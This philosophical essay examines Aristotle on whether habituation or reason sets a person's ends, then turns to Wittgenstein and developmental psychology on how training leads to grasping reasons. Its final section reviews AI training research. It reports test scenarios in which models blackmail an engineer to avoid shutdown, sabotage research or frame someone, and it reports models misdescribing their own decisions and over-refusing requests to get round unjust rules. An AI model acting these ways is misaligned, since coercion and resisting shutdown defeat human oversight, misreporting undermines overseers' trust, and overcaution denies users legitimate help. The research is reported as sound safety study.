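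According to Hämäläinen, in *Aristotle on the Cognition of Value*, later scholars mostly abandoned Walter's view that reason only finds means, because it fits badly with two chapters. In I.13 Aristotle says that reason urges people towards what is best, which would be strange if it only found means. In VI.13 he says that virtue in the strict sense involves right reason and does not merely agree with it. The opposing view is much older than Walter's. Aspasius, who wrote the earliest surviving commentary on the *Ethics* in the second century, held that reason tells even virtuous people what they must do. Walter's view still had occasional defenders in the twentieth century, such as William Fortenbaugh in 1964.

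### How an act comes to look good

Jessica Moss revived the idea that non-rational training sets people's ends in *Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (2011) and in a book of 2012, *Aristotle on the Apparent Good*. Her version is better than Walter's because she credits the non-rational part of the soul with much more than craving. Her main evidence comes from Aristotle's psychology, and especially from what he says about *phantasia*, usually translated "imagination". This is the capacity by which animals and people experience again something they perceived earlier. Hämäläinen reports the argument in detail, and Bermúdez explains the theory of animal behaviour behind it. Its main steps are these:

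1. To perceive something as pleasant is already to perceive it as good, in the sense of worth pursuing. An animal that enjoys a taste does not need to judge that the food is good.
2. *Phantasia* preserves such perceptions, so a thing can appear good when it is no longer present.
3. *Phantasia* belongs to the non-rational part of the soul. In *De Anima* III.10 Aristotle says that many people follow it against their knowledge (433a10–12). In *Eudemian Ethics* VII.2 he says that a thing can appear good to people who do not believe it is good, because appearance and belief are in different parts of the soul (1235b26–29).
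4. Habituation leads a person to take pleasure in virtuous acts, so such acts come to appear good to her.
5. Her intellect takes over this appearance, brings it under the concept "good", and deliberates about how to achieve what it shows.

Suppose that at seven the girl hands over some plums, sees her cousin cheer up, and is pleased. When the next bag arrives, she pictures sharing it and feels some of that pleasure again. Sharing now looks good to her before she has thought about it. Later she learns to call it fair and to plan for it. Moss can agree with other interpreters that the girl wants to share because she finds sharing good, but in Moss's sense, "finding" something good need not involve a rational judgment.

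An appearance of this kind is more than an urge because it can be accurate or misleading, whereas an itch cannot. Aristotle's example of a misleading appearance is the sun, which looks a foot across even to people who are sure that it is larger than the inhabited world (*De Anima* 428b3–4). He treats value similarly in III.4 of the *Ethics*, where the good person sees what is truly good in each case and most people are deceived by pleasure (1113a29–b1). Hume, by contrast, held that a passion does not represent anything and so cannot be true or false. On Moss's reading, Aristotle therefore agrees with Hume that reason plays little part in setting ends, but disagrees with him about what ends are. Her reading even allows that the girl came to see a reason through training, without any reasoning, as people with good eyesight see things without argument.

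A Humean can object that desire may cause the appearance. The hungry man notices the pie because he wants it. Aristotle himself says in *De Sensu* that the smell of food is pleasant to the hungry and not to those who have eaten (443b22–23). The food is the same, so how it appears depends on the animal. Perhaps sharing looks good to the girl only because she has acquired an appetite for it.

Moss could answer that the hungry animal isn't making a mistake, because food is better for it now than after a meal, and a healthy appetite tracks that difference. This answer is convincing for food, because we know independently what nourishes an animal. We can't establish as simply that sharing is good for the girl or that burning barns is bad for the boy. On Moss's reading, the intellect has no independent insight into the good that could settle the question, so the boy's intellect would adopt a false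 appearance as readily as the girl's adopted a true one.

Hämäläinen also objects that animals can pick out what pleases them and anyone with good eyes and a memory can recognise a rose, whereas Aristotle says that acting well is neither easy nor something everyone can do (1109a28–29). This is weak evidence against Moss, because Aristotle is talking about such things as giving the right amount to the right person, and she can attribute much of that to practical wisdom.

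A passage in *De Anima* III.11 is more of a problem for Moss. Aristotle says there that creatures that can reason compare options by a single standard and can make one image out of many (434a7–10). Hämäläinen infers that reason helps to select their ends. Moss thinks Aristotle is describing how rational creatures use images that perception supplied. His example is deciding whether to do one thing or another, so the passage may concern actions more than final ends, and Moss's reading seems possible.

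Hämäläinen also thinks that Moss's account gives Aristotle an incoherent view of moral responsibility. Aristotle addresses the difficulty in III.5, where he considers the objection that people all pursue what appears good to them but do not control how things appear. He replies that anyone who is somehow responsible for his own character is also somehow responsible for how things appear to him (1114a31–b3). The exchange fits Moss's account, since both sides assume that how a person's end appears to him depends on his character. Aristotle's reply is hard to apply to the girl, because she did not choose her parents. But she did not control her early training on any reading of Aristotle, so I.13 and VI.13 are better reasons to doubt Moss's account than III.5 is.

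### Working out what the end is

Her opponents often begin with the Greek phrase *ta pros to telos*, "the things towards the end". Translators used to write "means", but the phrase is broader. Bermúdez distinguishes three ways reason might deal with such things. It might find the means to a goal, as when the girl counts the plums and the cousins. It might specify the goal, by working out what would be fair today, when one cousin has missed lunch. Or it might coordinate her goals, by checking whether sharing this bag would break a promise to save it for her grandmother. David Wiggins, Terence Irwin and McDowell all defended versions of the second.

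If reason specifies goals, it does much of what people ordinarily call setting them. After her father asked about the hungry cousin, the girl began to consider need as well as numbers. She would have said both before and after that she was trying to be fair, but thinking had changed what she was trying to do.

Bermúdez replies that reason still depends on character. Reason can present an act as a way of being fair, but this will not make the act look good to someone who sees nothing good in fairness. That seems correct and fits the argument of the *Eudemian Ethics*. How much is left to reason depends on how definite the goal is. If character supplies "give every cousin the same number", reason has little to do beyond counting. If character supplies only "do what is noble", the girl and the boy in the feud may have the same goal and differ almost entirely in how they specify it. But then virtue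 would deserve little credit for making her goal right, since he has it too. An interpreter who relies on specification needs a goal between these two, and Aristotle does not say how definite the goal is.

Irwin and John Cooper go further, holding that practical wisdom includes a grasp of the end itself. They can explain the line in VI.12 by saying that "virtue" there means virtue in the strict sense, which contains practical wisdom. They can also cite VI.9, where Aristotle says that good deliberation is correctness about what is useful towards the end, "of which" practical wisdom is the true conception (1142b31–33). If "of which" refers to the end, practical wisdom grasps the end. But Hämäläinen points out that the grammar also allows it to refer to what is useful towards the end.

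Hämäläinen's best reply to the Hume-like reading is that Aristotle denies only that people reach their ends by inference. When he says that nobody deliberates about ends, or that no argument establishes them, he leaves open that people see them with the intellect. In VI.11 he says that intuitive reason (*nous*) grasps both the first starting points and the last particulars (1143a35–b1). A mathematician does not prove her axioms either, and we would not conclude that a non-rational part of her supplied them. The reply works well for III.3 but less well for VII.8, where Aristotle says that habituated virtue, rather than reason, teaches the starting points.

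Irwin and McDowell reject the Hume-like reading but disagree about what the girl got from her parents. According to Irwin, practical reason does not need training to supply its first principles. Training matters because people with unruly feelings cannot listen to reason "without distortion or distraction". On his view, her parents gave her the calm she needed to think about how to live, and through that thinking she came to understand why fairness is worth pursuing.

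In *Deliberation and Moral Development in Aristotle's Ethics* (1996), McDowell denies that the girl's training and her reason are separate sources of her end. He says that to shape her desires properly is to form the content of her practical wisdom. He suggests that Aristotle separates the virtues of character from those of intellect only as a convenient way to arrange the discussion. On this view, the girl was already acquiring an early form of practical wisdom when she learned to care about fair shares, so her reason did not get its end from a non-rational part of her.

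This view explains how the father's question changed what she thought and what she wanted together. It is harder to reconcile with Aristotle's criticism of Socrates for treating the virtues as forms of practical wisdom. If shaping her desires and forming her practical wisdom are one process with one result, then Socrates was wrong about very little.

Cochran places the grasp of the end still later in life. He thinks that practical wisdom, like the other intellectual virtues, comes from teaching, and concludes that a practically wise person must have been taught what the human good is. On this view, the girl could be well trained and thoughtful at thirty and still lack practical wisdom because nobody had taught her philosophy. That is hard to believe, and the argument does not quite prove it. Aristotle says in II.1 only that intellectual virtue comes *mainly* from teaching, and in VI.8 he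 denies that practical wisdom is scientific knowledge (1142a23–24).

### What experience adds

Jimenez (2019), in *Empeiria and Good Habits in Aristotle's Ethics*, thinks this debate has neglected experience (*empeiria*), which Aristotle mentions often. She agrees with Moss that good habits give a person the right ends, but she thinks practical wisdom also needs experience, which teaches the person to recognise those ends in particular situations and find ways of achieving them.

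She begins by distinguishing two faults that, according to Aristotle in I.3, keep the young from getting much out of his lectures. They are inexperienced, and they habitually follow their feelings. Time is enough to cure the first fault, but some people still follow their feelings in middle age. In VI.7 Aristotle illustrates what inexperienced people lack with the example of a man who knows that light meats are healthy but not which meats are light. He will not make anyone healthy, and someone who knows that the meat of birds is light will do better (1141b16–21).

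Her strongest evidence is the comparison of soldiers in III.8. Professional soldiers recognize false alarms and are skilled with their weapons, but they are the first to run when the danger becomes too great. The citizen soldiers, who act from shame, have less experience but stay at their posts. Experience and good habits must therefore be different things, since a person can have one without the other.

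The same can happen when the girl shares plums at fifteen. She sincerely wants to be fair, but a shy cousin tells her he has had enough, and she believes him and eats the rest. Her end is right, but she has misread the situation. After a few more visits she knows that he always says this. A market trader may also learn over the years which children never complain, and he may use that knowledge to sell them bruised fruit. Experience has taught him about children without making fairness one of his ends.

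Iakovos Vasiliou argues that a good upbringing is itself the relevant experience. He points out that in *Metaphysics* I.1 Aristotle says experienced people know "the that" without "the because", the same terms he uses of well-brought-up students in *Ethics* I.4. Jimenez replies that Aristotle recognises several ways of reaching starting points, and that these can include both experience and habituation. She also objects that Moss treats practical experience as a matter of past pleasures and pains, which leaves out what people learn about the world they act in.

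This division of labour seems less strict than the Humean one, in which ends come from one source and information from another. Jimenez holds that good habits also give a person a grasp of what makes virtuous acts worth choosing, though she deliberately leaves open whether that grasp is rational. And what the girl learned about her shy cousin was more than a means, because she learned to recognise a case in which fairness was at stake. Some of what Moss credits to trained feeling, and Irwin to reasoning, may come from having dealt with many people. In VI.11 Aristotle advises us to attend to the unproved sayings of older and experienced people as much as to demonstrations, because experience has given them an eye for things.

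### Passages that fit neither reading

Aristotle uses the image of an eye again in VI.12, in a passage both sides need to explain. He says that the "eye of the soul" does not reach its proper condition without virtue, because the best end appears only to the good person, and vice distorts people's view and deceives them about the starting points of action (1144a29–36). Moss thinks people see the end through trained feeling, so it is odd that Aristotle gives the eye to the intellect. Irwin thinks training only keeps the feelings quiet, which makes it harder to explain why bad character deceives people instead of merely distracting them. McDowell has the least trouble with the passage because he does not try to say whether feeling or intellect sees the end.

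Almost every interpretation has trouble explaining the incontinent person. Aristotle says in VII.8 that he is better than the self-indulgent person because the best thing in him, the starting point, is preserved (1151a24–26). So the brother who eats the plums still has the right end, although he lacks the virtue that is supposed to make ends right. Moss cannot easily trace his end to well-trained feelings, since his feelings led him astray. Irwin can say that the brother's reason grasped the end, but Aristotle says a few lines earlier that reason does not teach the starting points.

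De Sousa deals with the brother by distinguishing several senses of "end". A soldier may conclude that he should stand his ground to save a comrade, and then run away. Saving the comrade was the end his deliberation served, but fear moved him. Similarly, fairness can be the brother's end even when appetite moves him. De Sousa then proposes that a person can aim at a fine end without aiming at it for its own sake. The brother might aim to be fair because fairness is honourable and meanness is shameful, which will usually lead him to the right acts. Reason is enough for that, but on this proposal only full virtue makes an end right in the further sense that a person pursues it because it is fine.

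This explains how someone without virtue can have a good end, and it is consistent with VI.12. But it implies that no incontinent person values fairness for itself. Curzer says the opposite about people like the brother, and experience seems to support him. A man who has eaten his cousin's plums may be sorry because his cousin went without, even if nobody will ever know.

The review article *Commentary on Pearson* supports what it calls the Combo interpretation, on which desire specifies some goals, reason others, and sometimes both do. The brother could then have reasoned his way to fairness, while his sister came to it through training and thought together. This reading fits more of the passages than any single rule does. But in VI.12 and the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle writes as if he were stating a rule.

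## How training that gives no reasons could lead to grasping them

However much reason contributes to a grown woman's ends, her parents began shaping her before she could follow an explanation. They made her share plums at four and say "thank you" well before that. If they gave her no reasons at the time, or none she could understand, it is puzzling that she later came to grasp any.

Philosophers of education ask how habits could turn into reflective judgment in children who can already talk. Readers of Wittgenstein raise another form of the puzzle, which is how training could give concepts to an infant who has none.

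### Peters and Kant on habit

Richard Peters presented the puzzle about judgment in *Reason and Habit*, a 1963 paper he reprinted in 1974. He wanted people to grow up able to think for themselves about morality. But young children cannot do this, and reasoned discussion has little effect on them in the years when adults can most easily shape them. Adults therefore have to rely on habit and example, which seem likely to produce someone who simply does as she was brought up to do. Peters had to explain how children could "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition", a line Harðarson (2021) quotes in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection*.

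Harðarson considers this a dilemma for any broadly Aristotelian account, though not a paradox in the logical sense. Aristotle thought that people become able to follow reason by being habituated from outside, but he did not explain in detail how this could make them autonomous. If the girl's parents wait until she can discuss fairness, she will have had ten years' practice at grabbing. If they start when she is four, she may share automatically at fifteen and take offence if anyone asks why.

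Immanuel Kant takes a harsher view of habit. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says that if practising virtue became a habit, a person would lose some of her freedom in adopting her principles, which he thinks distinguishes acts done from duty. He also worries that a merely mechanical aptitude does not prepare people for new situations or protect them against new temptations.

Aristotle could agree about new situations, since he thinks a just person has to consider what suits the occasion. But this reply only shows that virtue differs from mechanical habit, whereas Peters asked how habit could lead to virtue.

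The reply also does not remove Kant's worry about freedom. Aristotle counts a just woman's firm and unchangeable character as an achievement. A Kantian may find this troubling, because her parents did much to fix her character before she had any say in it.

### Learning to say "thank you"

Vigani (2024), in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, argues that the paradox depends on misreading Aristotle. The paradox assumes that adults first drill habits into children and only then try to teach them to think. But Aristotle says that people must keep practising as adults, so practice has to overlap with teaching. He also says that practice requires teachers, whereas mindless drill would need only someone to enforce it. In the *Politics*, he recommends games and no lessons until the age of five, then two years of watching other children at lessons. This would not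 leave long for habits to harden before reasoning began.

Vigani then examines how parents teach the habit of saying "please" and "thank you". They use the words in front of a baby before she can speak. When she starts asking for things, they repeat her request with the missing word, and she copies them. Later they ask, "What do you say?" Later still, they only clear their throats or raise an eyebrow. None of this tells the child that thanking people is right, or why. But when a parent only raises an eyebrow, she has to think a little to work out what she has forgotten.

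The prompts also train her attention. Once a small child has her plum, she usually looks at it. An adult who stands waiting makes her look back at the person who gave it to her. After hundreds of repetitions, she may notice without a prompt that someone has done something for her. This is why Vigani thinks forming habits is part of how virtuous people come to see the world correctly. If, when she is fifteen, her brother asks her why they bother to thank bus drivers, she can give a better answer than "because we always have", since years of thanking people have made her aware of what they do for her.

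Vigani supports this with examples from research on sport in which repetition makes people more perceptive. Expert cricket batters can tell a good deal about where a ball will bounce from the bowler's stride and release, which a novice can see but cannot use. Baseball players at Duke University practise with virtual-reality pitches, calling each one a ball or a strike. After each correct call, the simulation stops earlier in the next pitch, so the player has to learn to judge from less and less of the ball's flight.

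Habit may also protect people from temptation better than Kant feared. The psychologist Wendy Wood, whom Vigani cites, says that habits resist change and can continue after the rewards that helped form them have stopped, though this is just as true of bad habits.

Some training doesn't fit neatly under either teaching or habituation. Vigani describes a ski instructor who asks a group facing an icy slope whether it is better to stand on both feet or on the downhill foot, then has them try both and tell him what they think. The girl's father did something similar when he asked her about the hungry cousin. He gave her no argument, but he made it likely that she would find a reason for herself.

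Vigani's account shows that forming a habit need not dull a child's judgment, but not how often parents manage this. She says she is not claiming that most of them do, and she allows that coercion or mindless conditioning could produce the same polite words. Peters thought the puzzle was ultimately one for developmental psychology.

The comparison with sport also has a limit. A batter soon finds out whether he judged the ball correctly. The girl can also check whether thanks please her grandmother as she expected, but her grandmother's pleasure does not settle whether the girl owed her thanks. Vigani says that through manners children come to see, correctly, that human beings deserve respect. But if the girl's family thank their guests and never their servants, the same kind of practice will train her to notice what guests do for her and overlook what servants do. We need an ethical argument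 about who deserves respect to say that she sees correctly in the first case and misses something in the second.

### From mere animal to thinker

A toddler who can respond to a raised eyebrow already understands a good deal. Wittgenstein often describes an earlier stage, when children first learn to speak, and calls what adults do then "training". His German word, *Abrichtung*, normally applies to animals. Friesen says in *Lost in Translation* that this word is a challenge for philosophers of education who draw on Wittgenstein's work. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore complained that Wittgenstein says nothing intelligible about how training could lead to learning in a creature that does not yet have a mind.

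McDowell faces the same complaint. In *Mind and World*, he says that human beings "are born mere animals" and become thinkers and agents mainly by learning a language. Bakhurst (2015) explains in *Training, Transformation and Education* that views of this type usually describe a child's progress in three stages. She first conforms to a correct practice without understanding it, then understands it increasingly well, and finally masters it and can be guided by reasons. At one, for example, she says "ta" when handed a plum because adults have got her to repeat it. At three, she knows that people say it when they are given things. At ten, she can thank someone sincerely and tell when thanks would sound sarcastic.

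It is hard to explain how she gets from conforming to understanding. Suppose her mother corrects her when she forgets to say "ta". If the girl takes this as a sign that she did something wrong, she already has some idea of right and wrong ways to do things. If she does not take it that way, the correction only makes her more likely to say "ta" next time, as rewarding a dog with a biscuit for sitting makes it more likely to sit again. More corrections would strengthen the tendency, but they do not seem to give her understanding.

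Michael Luntley's *Training and Learning* (2008) and Sebastian Rödl's work on education and autonomy raise objections of this kind. According to *On Learning, Playfulness, and Becoming Human* (2018), both argue that a child who can learn from an adult must already have some rational faculty, even before she can speak.

Meredith Williams, who defends Wittgenstein's emphasis on training, distinguishes it from conditioning. Conditioning gives a creature tendencies to respond, whereas training is meant to make a learner conform to a practice with standards. The learner does not yet know these standards, but the adults do, and as a courtesy they treat her "ta" as thanks before she can thank anyone.

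Bakhurst objects that this distinction only acknowledges the problem Luntley raised. He seems right, because on Williams's account the trainer's aim is what makes training different. Dog owners extend a similar courtesy when they say that the dog is asking to go out or knows he isn't allowed on the sofa. But the dog never goes on to ask why he isn't allowed, so the courtesy alone cannot explain why a child does.

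Jeff Stickney, replying to Luntley in *Training and Mastery of Techniques in Wittgenstein's Later Philosophy* (2008), insists that learning by training is different from learning by reasoning. In *Wittgenstein's Relevance to Philosophy of Education*, he sides with José Medina, who holds that training gradually gives learners autonomy and mastery. This gradual change weakens the dilemma about the mother's correction, which assumes that the girl either understands it as a correction or does not. She may half understand it, and understand it better as she also learns to ask, offer and refuse. Simpson (2013), in *Wittgenstein & Stage-Setting*, says that Wittgenstein in his later work attacks the intellectualist assumptions that people naturally bring to this subject. One of these may be that understanding is all or nothing. But even a gradual change needs an explanation, especially since it happens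 to children and not to dogs.

Stickney also denies that empirical research could solve the philosophical problems Wittgenstein was addressing. We cannot learn what counts as understanding a word by watching infants. But the three-stage picture also includes a claim about what infants are like before they can speak, and observation can show that this claim is wrong.

### What the infant brings

In 2011, McDowell withdrew the claim that human beings are born mere animals. Philosophers influenced by him now often say that reason belongs to the kind of animal that humans are. Longworth (2023), in *Review of Reason in Nature*, finds this idea behind a recent collection of essays on McDowell's themes, whose editors hold that rationality transforms human perception, motivation and bodily action generally. On such a view, a newborn girl is already a rational animal although she cannot yet reason,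 much as a kitten belongs to a species of hunters before it has caught anything. Training therefore does not have to turn her into a different kind of creature, but the view does not explain what happens between her birth and when she first asks for reasons.

Bakhurst describes those years more fully. He agrees with Rödl that "training" is a poor word for what passes between parents and infants. Rödl thinks this refutes the view that upbringing transforms infants into thinkers. Bakhurst thinks the view only needs revision, and he revises it by drawing on the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky and on Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who studies children and apes.

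Vygotsky's best-known example is how babies learn to point. Suppose that, as a baby, the girl reaches for a plum that is too far away, and her hand stays stretched out. Her mother sees this and passes her the plum. After this has happened often enough, the girl makes the movement for her mother to see, and it has become a way of pointing. Her mother's response helped to give the gesture its meaning, as Williams would expect. But the girl began the exchange, and her mother was not training her to do anything.

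Tomasello's work suggests that children begin to share attention and aims with another person around their first birthday. A baby looks at a plum, then at her mother, then back at the plum, and the two are now attending to it together. Bakhurst reports that this sort of cooperation needs no established rules, and that children are not at ease with a group's norms until about three. He thinks infants and adults mostly negotiate with each other in these early exchanges, so training is only one of several ways children come to share the norms of those around them.

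This helps explain how the girl can learn from her mother's correction without first knowing that "ta" is the correct thing to say. She and her mother are already doing something together with the plum, so she can notice that something is missing when her mother pauses.

Young children also seem to have some concern for other people before anyone rewards them for it. Vigani cites an experiment that Felix Warneken and Tomasello published in 2008. After 20-month-old children helped an adult, the experimenters gave some of them a material reward, praised others, and gave the rest neither. When the children had further chances to help, those who had received the material reward helped less than those in the other two groups.

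If the children had been helping only for what they could get, a reward should not have made them less helpful later. The result suggests that they already had some motive to help, which the reward weakened. They may not have been born with this motive, since they had lived in families for 20 months, and they may simply have liked helping rather than seen a reason to help. But the result counts against the idea that parents have only a toddler's appetites and fears to work with.

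Rödl draws a bolder conclusion from joint attention. According to *On Learning, Playfulness, and Becoming Human*, he treats it as the sign of a uniquely rational consciousness already active in the child. The article finds this description of infancy too intellectual to be convincing and proposes that children come to share norms through play. In peekaboo, for example, a baby who squeals when her father keeps his hands over his face for too long has some sense of how the game should go, though she could not state a rule.

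This is easier to believe than that she is thinking rationally. However, the article takes its idea of play mainly from the historian Johan Huizinga, who groups infants' play with that of young animals and reserves the higher forms for human culture. Puppies also object when a playmate bites too hard. So the account still has to explain how a baby's play develops into something that a puppy's does not.

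Some of this disagreement is about words. Bakhurst notes that McDowell's standard for thinking is high, since it requires a network of concepts and self-consciousness. Tomasello credits even apes with intentions, because they can imagine a situation, work out what to do and monitor the likely results. McDowell could accept that infants and apes do all this and still deny that it is thinking in his sense.

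Bakhurst also discusses Ian Hacking's suggestion that autistic children do not develop as Vygotsky describes. Many of them share attention less readily in infancy, yet many grow up to be scrupulous about reasons, including reasons of fairness. If Hacking is right, the early exchanges that Bakhurst emphasises may be the usual way into the space of reasons but not the only one.

### Creating, developing or directing a capacity for reasons

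The claim that upbringing makes people responsive to reasons could mean at least three things:

1. Training creates the capacity to respond to reasons in a creature that had no such capacity.
2. Training develops a capacity that a child already has in a simpler form.
3. Training directs this capacity to particular reasons that the child had not appreciated.

Luntley and Rödl object mainly to the claim that training creates the capacity to respond to reasons, but an Aristotelian does not have to claim this. Aristotle thinks that habit completes an ability people have by nature. When the girl's parents begin making her share, she can already talk and ask why. She knows that rain is a reason to wear a coat, and she protests if her brother gets more juice. Her parents can therefore teach her the reason for sharing without having given her the ability to respond to reasons. Similarly, our inability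 to fully explain how children learn their first words is no reason to doubt that they can learn chess.

The Aristotelian most needs the claim that training directs the capacity to particular reasons. At four, the girl can see that her cousin has no plums, but this does not strike her as a reason to give him any. Her parents need not offer an argument, because the fact that favours sharing is already in front of her. Having to share gets her to take account of that fact, and so could lead her to grasp it as a reason.

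The Aristotelian account also requires that training develop the capacity to some extent, because the girl must be able to judge new cases and notice when her parents were wrong. Peters's paradox is a serious challenge here, since an upbringing could direct a child to a good reason but leave her so unwilling to question anything that she never found another. If the girl learned to share with her cousins in this way, she might never wonder whether she also owed something to the servant's child.

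A Humean will say that "directing" attention is just instilling a desire, since desires also direct attention. The research on infants does not rule this out. It shows what children can attend to and what they care about, and a Humean can treat what they care about as the desires that training works on.

The uncles also directed the boy's attention to insults and to who had witnessed them. No account of how children learn can settle whether those insults gave him a reason for revenge. But even without settling that, we can sometimes tell whether an upbringing also developed a child's capacity to respond to reasons. If the uncles hit the boy whenever he asked what the neighbours had done, they made him less able to discover a mistake. If they let him ask, and even sent him to hear the neighbours' side, he had a better chance of discovering one, though he might still have burned the barn.

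## Training AI systems by example and by explanation, 2018–2026

Developers of AI systems can train copies of one model on different material and give all the copies the same test. Nobody can run a similar comparison by bringing up the same child twice, once with explanations and once without. The results may not apply to children, but they help separate the effect of showing good conduct from the effect of explaining why it is good.

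A language model is a program that learns patterns from an enormous amount of human writing and uses them to produce text. Developers then train it further to shape its conduct. They give it example answers and adjust it to make similar answers more likely. They also have it generate its own answers, have people or another model rate them, and adjust it to make highly rated answers more likely. Some developers also write down principles and use them to compose and correct the examples. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its principles a constitution. According to Lawfare, a website about law and security, the document is more than 20,000 words long and resembles the "character bible" a screenwriter might use.

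The ratings, which engineers call "rewards", are only numbers that determine how the training process adjusts the model. The term does not imply that the model enjoys them, whereas Burnyeat's learner comes to enjoy just acts.

### Moral exemplars and simulated virtues

Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, treat Aristotle's account of habituation as a guide for engineers. They propose that designers first build a system that can form dispositions, then put it in surroundings where it can learn good ones. Its rewards would come from people's reactions, reflection on its own past acts, and observation of moral exemplars (people whose conduct is worth imitating).

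Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from her behaviour. This is more ambitious than copying her acts, but sharing for praise looks the same as sharing for its own sake. If a system's only data showed a girl sharing plums in front of her mother, it could not infer whether she was aiming at fairness or at approval.

Berberich and Diepold would call a machine moral for practical purposes if people could not tell its moral behaviour from a human being's. They set aside whether it would really be moral. Aristotle would not accept this test, because he thinks a person can do just acts without being just.

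Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, points out that people disagree about who the exemplars are, and that a machine that imitates them will be only as good as they are. He therefore gives his simulated agents a goal instead. The agents face a tragedy of the commons, in which each has an interest in looking after itself but all do badly if nobody cooperates. Artificial neural networks serve as the agents' virtues, determining how each agent acts in its circumstances. Training strengthens dispositions that produce acts raising the agent's *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for flourishing, and weakens those that produce acts lowering it.

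Stenseke reports that the agents acquired dispositions from experience and used them to handle cooperation problems. But he had defined their *eudaimonia* in advance as a quantity, so they could learn which dispositions increased it but not whether it was worth increasing. In this respect they fit the Humean reading of Aristotle, on which reason does not choose a person's ends. The experiment shows that practice can produce cooperative dispositions, but neither side of the dispute about upbringing denies this.

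*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that uses a human judge's feedback to learn which considerations are reasons, without a fixed ethical theory. This training is closer to how the girl's parents taught her. But if one of the uncles were the judge, the agent would learn that an insult is a reason for revenge. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) draw on recent philosophy of reasons and norms in seeking clearer criteria for when such an agent's behaviour counts as moral.

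### Refusals with and without reasons

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training a model not to behave this way. They measured how often a model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime, and mostly report results for Claude Sonnet 4.

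The researchers began with about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it. They then produced more transcripts of the same kind, but gave the model extra instructions, such as to think carefully about what was right and to be honest. They deleted these instructions before training. The AI resisted every temptation in both sets, but in the second it tended to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the opportunity to do wrong.

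The researchers also tried training on conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, was tempted. The user described a dilemma in which they could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the AI gave careful advice. The table shows the average rate of misconduct after each kind of training. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Training material | Approximate amount | Misconduct in the tests |
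|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting similar temptations, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advising users about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The plain examples closely resembled the test but helped surprisingly little. Training on advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much material about temptations, although advising a user is very different from finding evidence of an engineer's affair in a company's email. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of misconduct.

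By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases similar to the test, almost never resorted to blackmail in it. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

These figures do not isolate the effect of giving reasons. The most effective instructions also told the model to be open, respect established rules and leave final decisions to people. In one sample transcript, the AI plans how to record the problem and object through the proper channels. The transcripts with more reasoning may therefore also have shown better conduct.

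The results from training on advice also leave it unclear whether the reasons made the difference. Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and when the researchers skipped this step, the rate of misconduct after training was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. But the rewriting could have improved the answers' recommendations as well as their reasons. A cleaner experiment would keep the recommendations and remove only the reasons.

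Anthropic was also testing its own models. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited range of situations and that they do not fully understand why some of their methods work. Training on reasoning also does not always have an advantage. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) reports that, at larger scale, models rewarded for moral reasoning did about as well as models rewarded for their acts.

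Still, the pattern has some independent support. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) finds that what models learn about moral judgment carries over mainly to cases like those in training, and that additional information seems to reduce their reliance on this similarity.

### What better transfer would show

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. In Aristotle's terms, which they do not use, the plain examples may have taught the model only "the that", and the explanations something like "the because".

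A simpler explanation is that reasons carry more information. If a transcript shows only that an AI did not blackmail an engineer, a model could learn many lessons from it, such as never to mention affairs or never to interfere with a shutdown. If the AI adds that it would be wrong to use someone's private life to coerce him, this rules out most of those lessons and identifies a feature that many other cases share. Even a system that only learned patterns in text would then do better on new cases.

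But carrying information and giving understanding are not clearly separate. When the girl's father asked whether equal shares were fair to a hungry cousin, he also drew her attention to a feature common to many cases. She understood why it mattered, rather than merely reacting to it, partly because she could use what she had learned in other ways, such as telling when hunger was irrelevant or noticing that her own family had overlooked it. To find something like "the because" in a model, we would have to look for abilities of this kind, and for signs that the reasons it gives affect what it does.

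*Self-CTRL* (2026) reports that models often misdescribe how they made their decisions and fail to follow principles they have stated. It tries two remedies, training a model's explanations to predict its behaviour better and training its behaviour to fit its explanations. The first could help a model describe its habits more accurately without giving it any better reason for them. The second is closer to acting on a reason, but a model could learn to conform to a principle without understanding why anyone should accept it.

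In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes a test of whether models can tell when a rule does not deserve to be obeyed. He and his colleagues asked models to help users get round unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules, and also made requests that a model ought to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds of request at nearly the same rate. Claude and Google's Gemini distinguished between them better, but were also too inclined to enforce bad rules. Someone who understands the point of a rule should see when following it would be pointless. Lazar thinks the failure comes from how developers train the models, not from a lack of ability.

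Kutasov and colleagues also offer an explanation that concerns character more than understanding. They think when safety training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. To counter this, they trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, which often included the characters' reasons. In one experiment, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. They are not sure which features of the stories matter, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

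This character does not seem very firm. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think". Aristotle requires a just person to act from a firm and unchangeable character, and we would doubt a woman's honesty if it depended on people using her real name.

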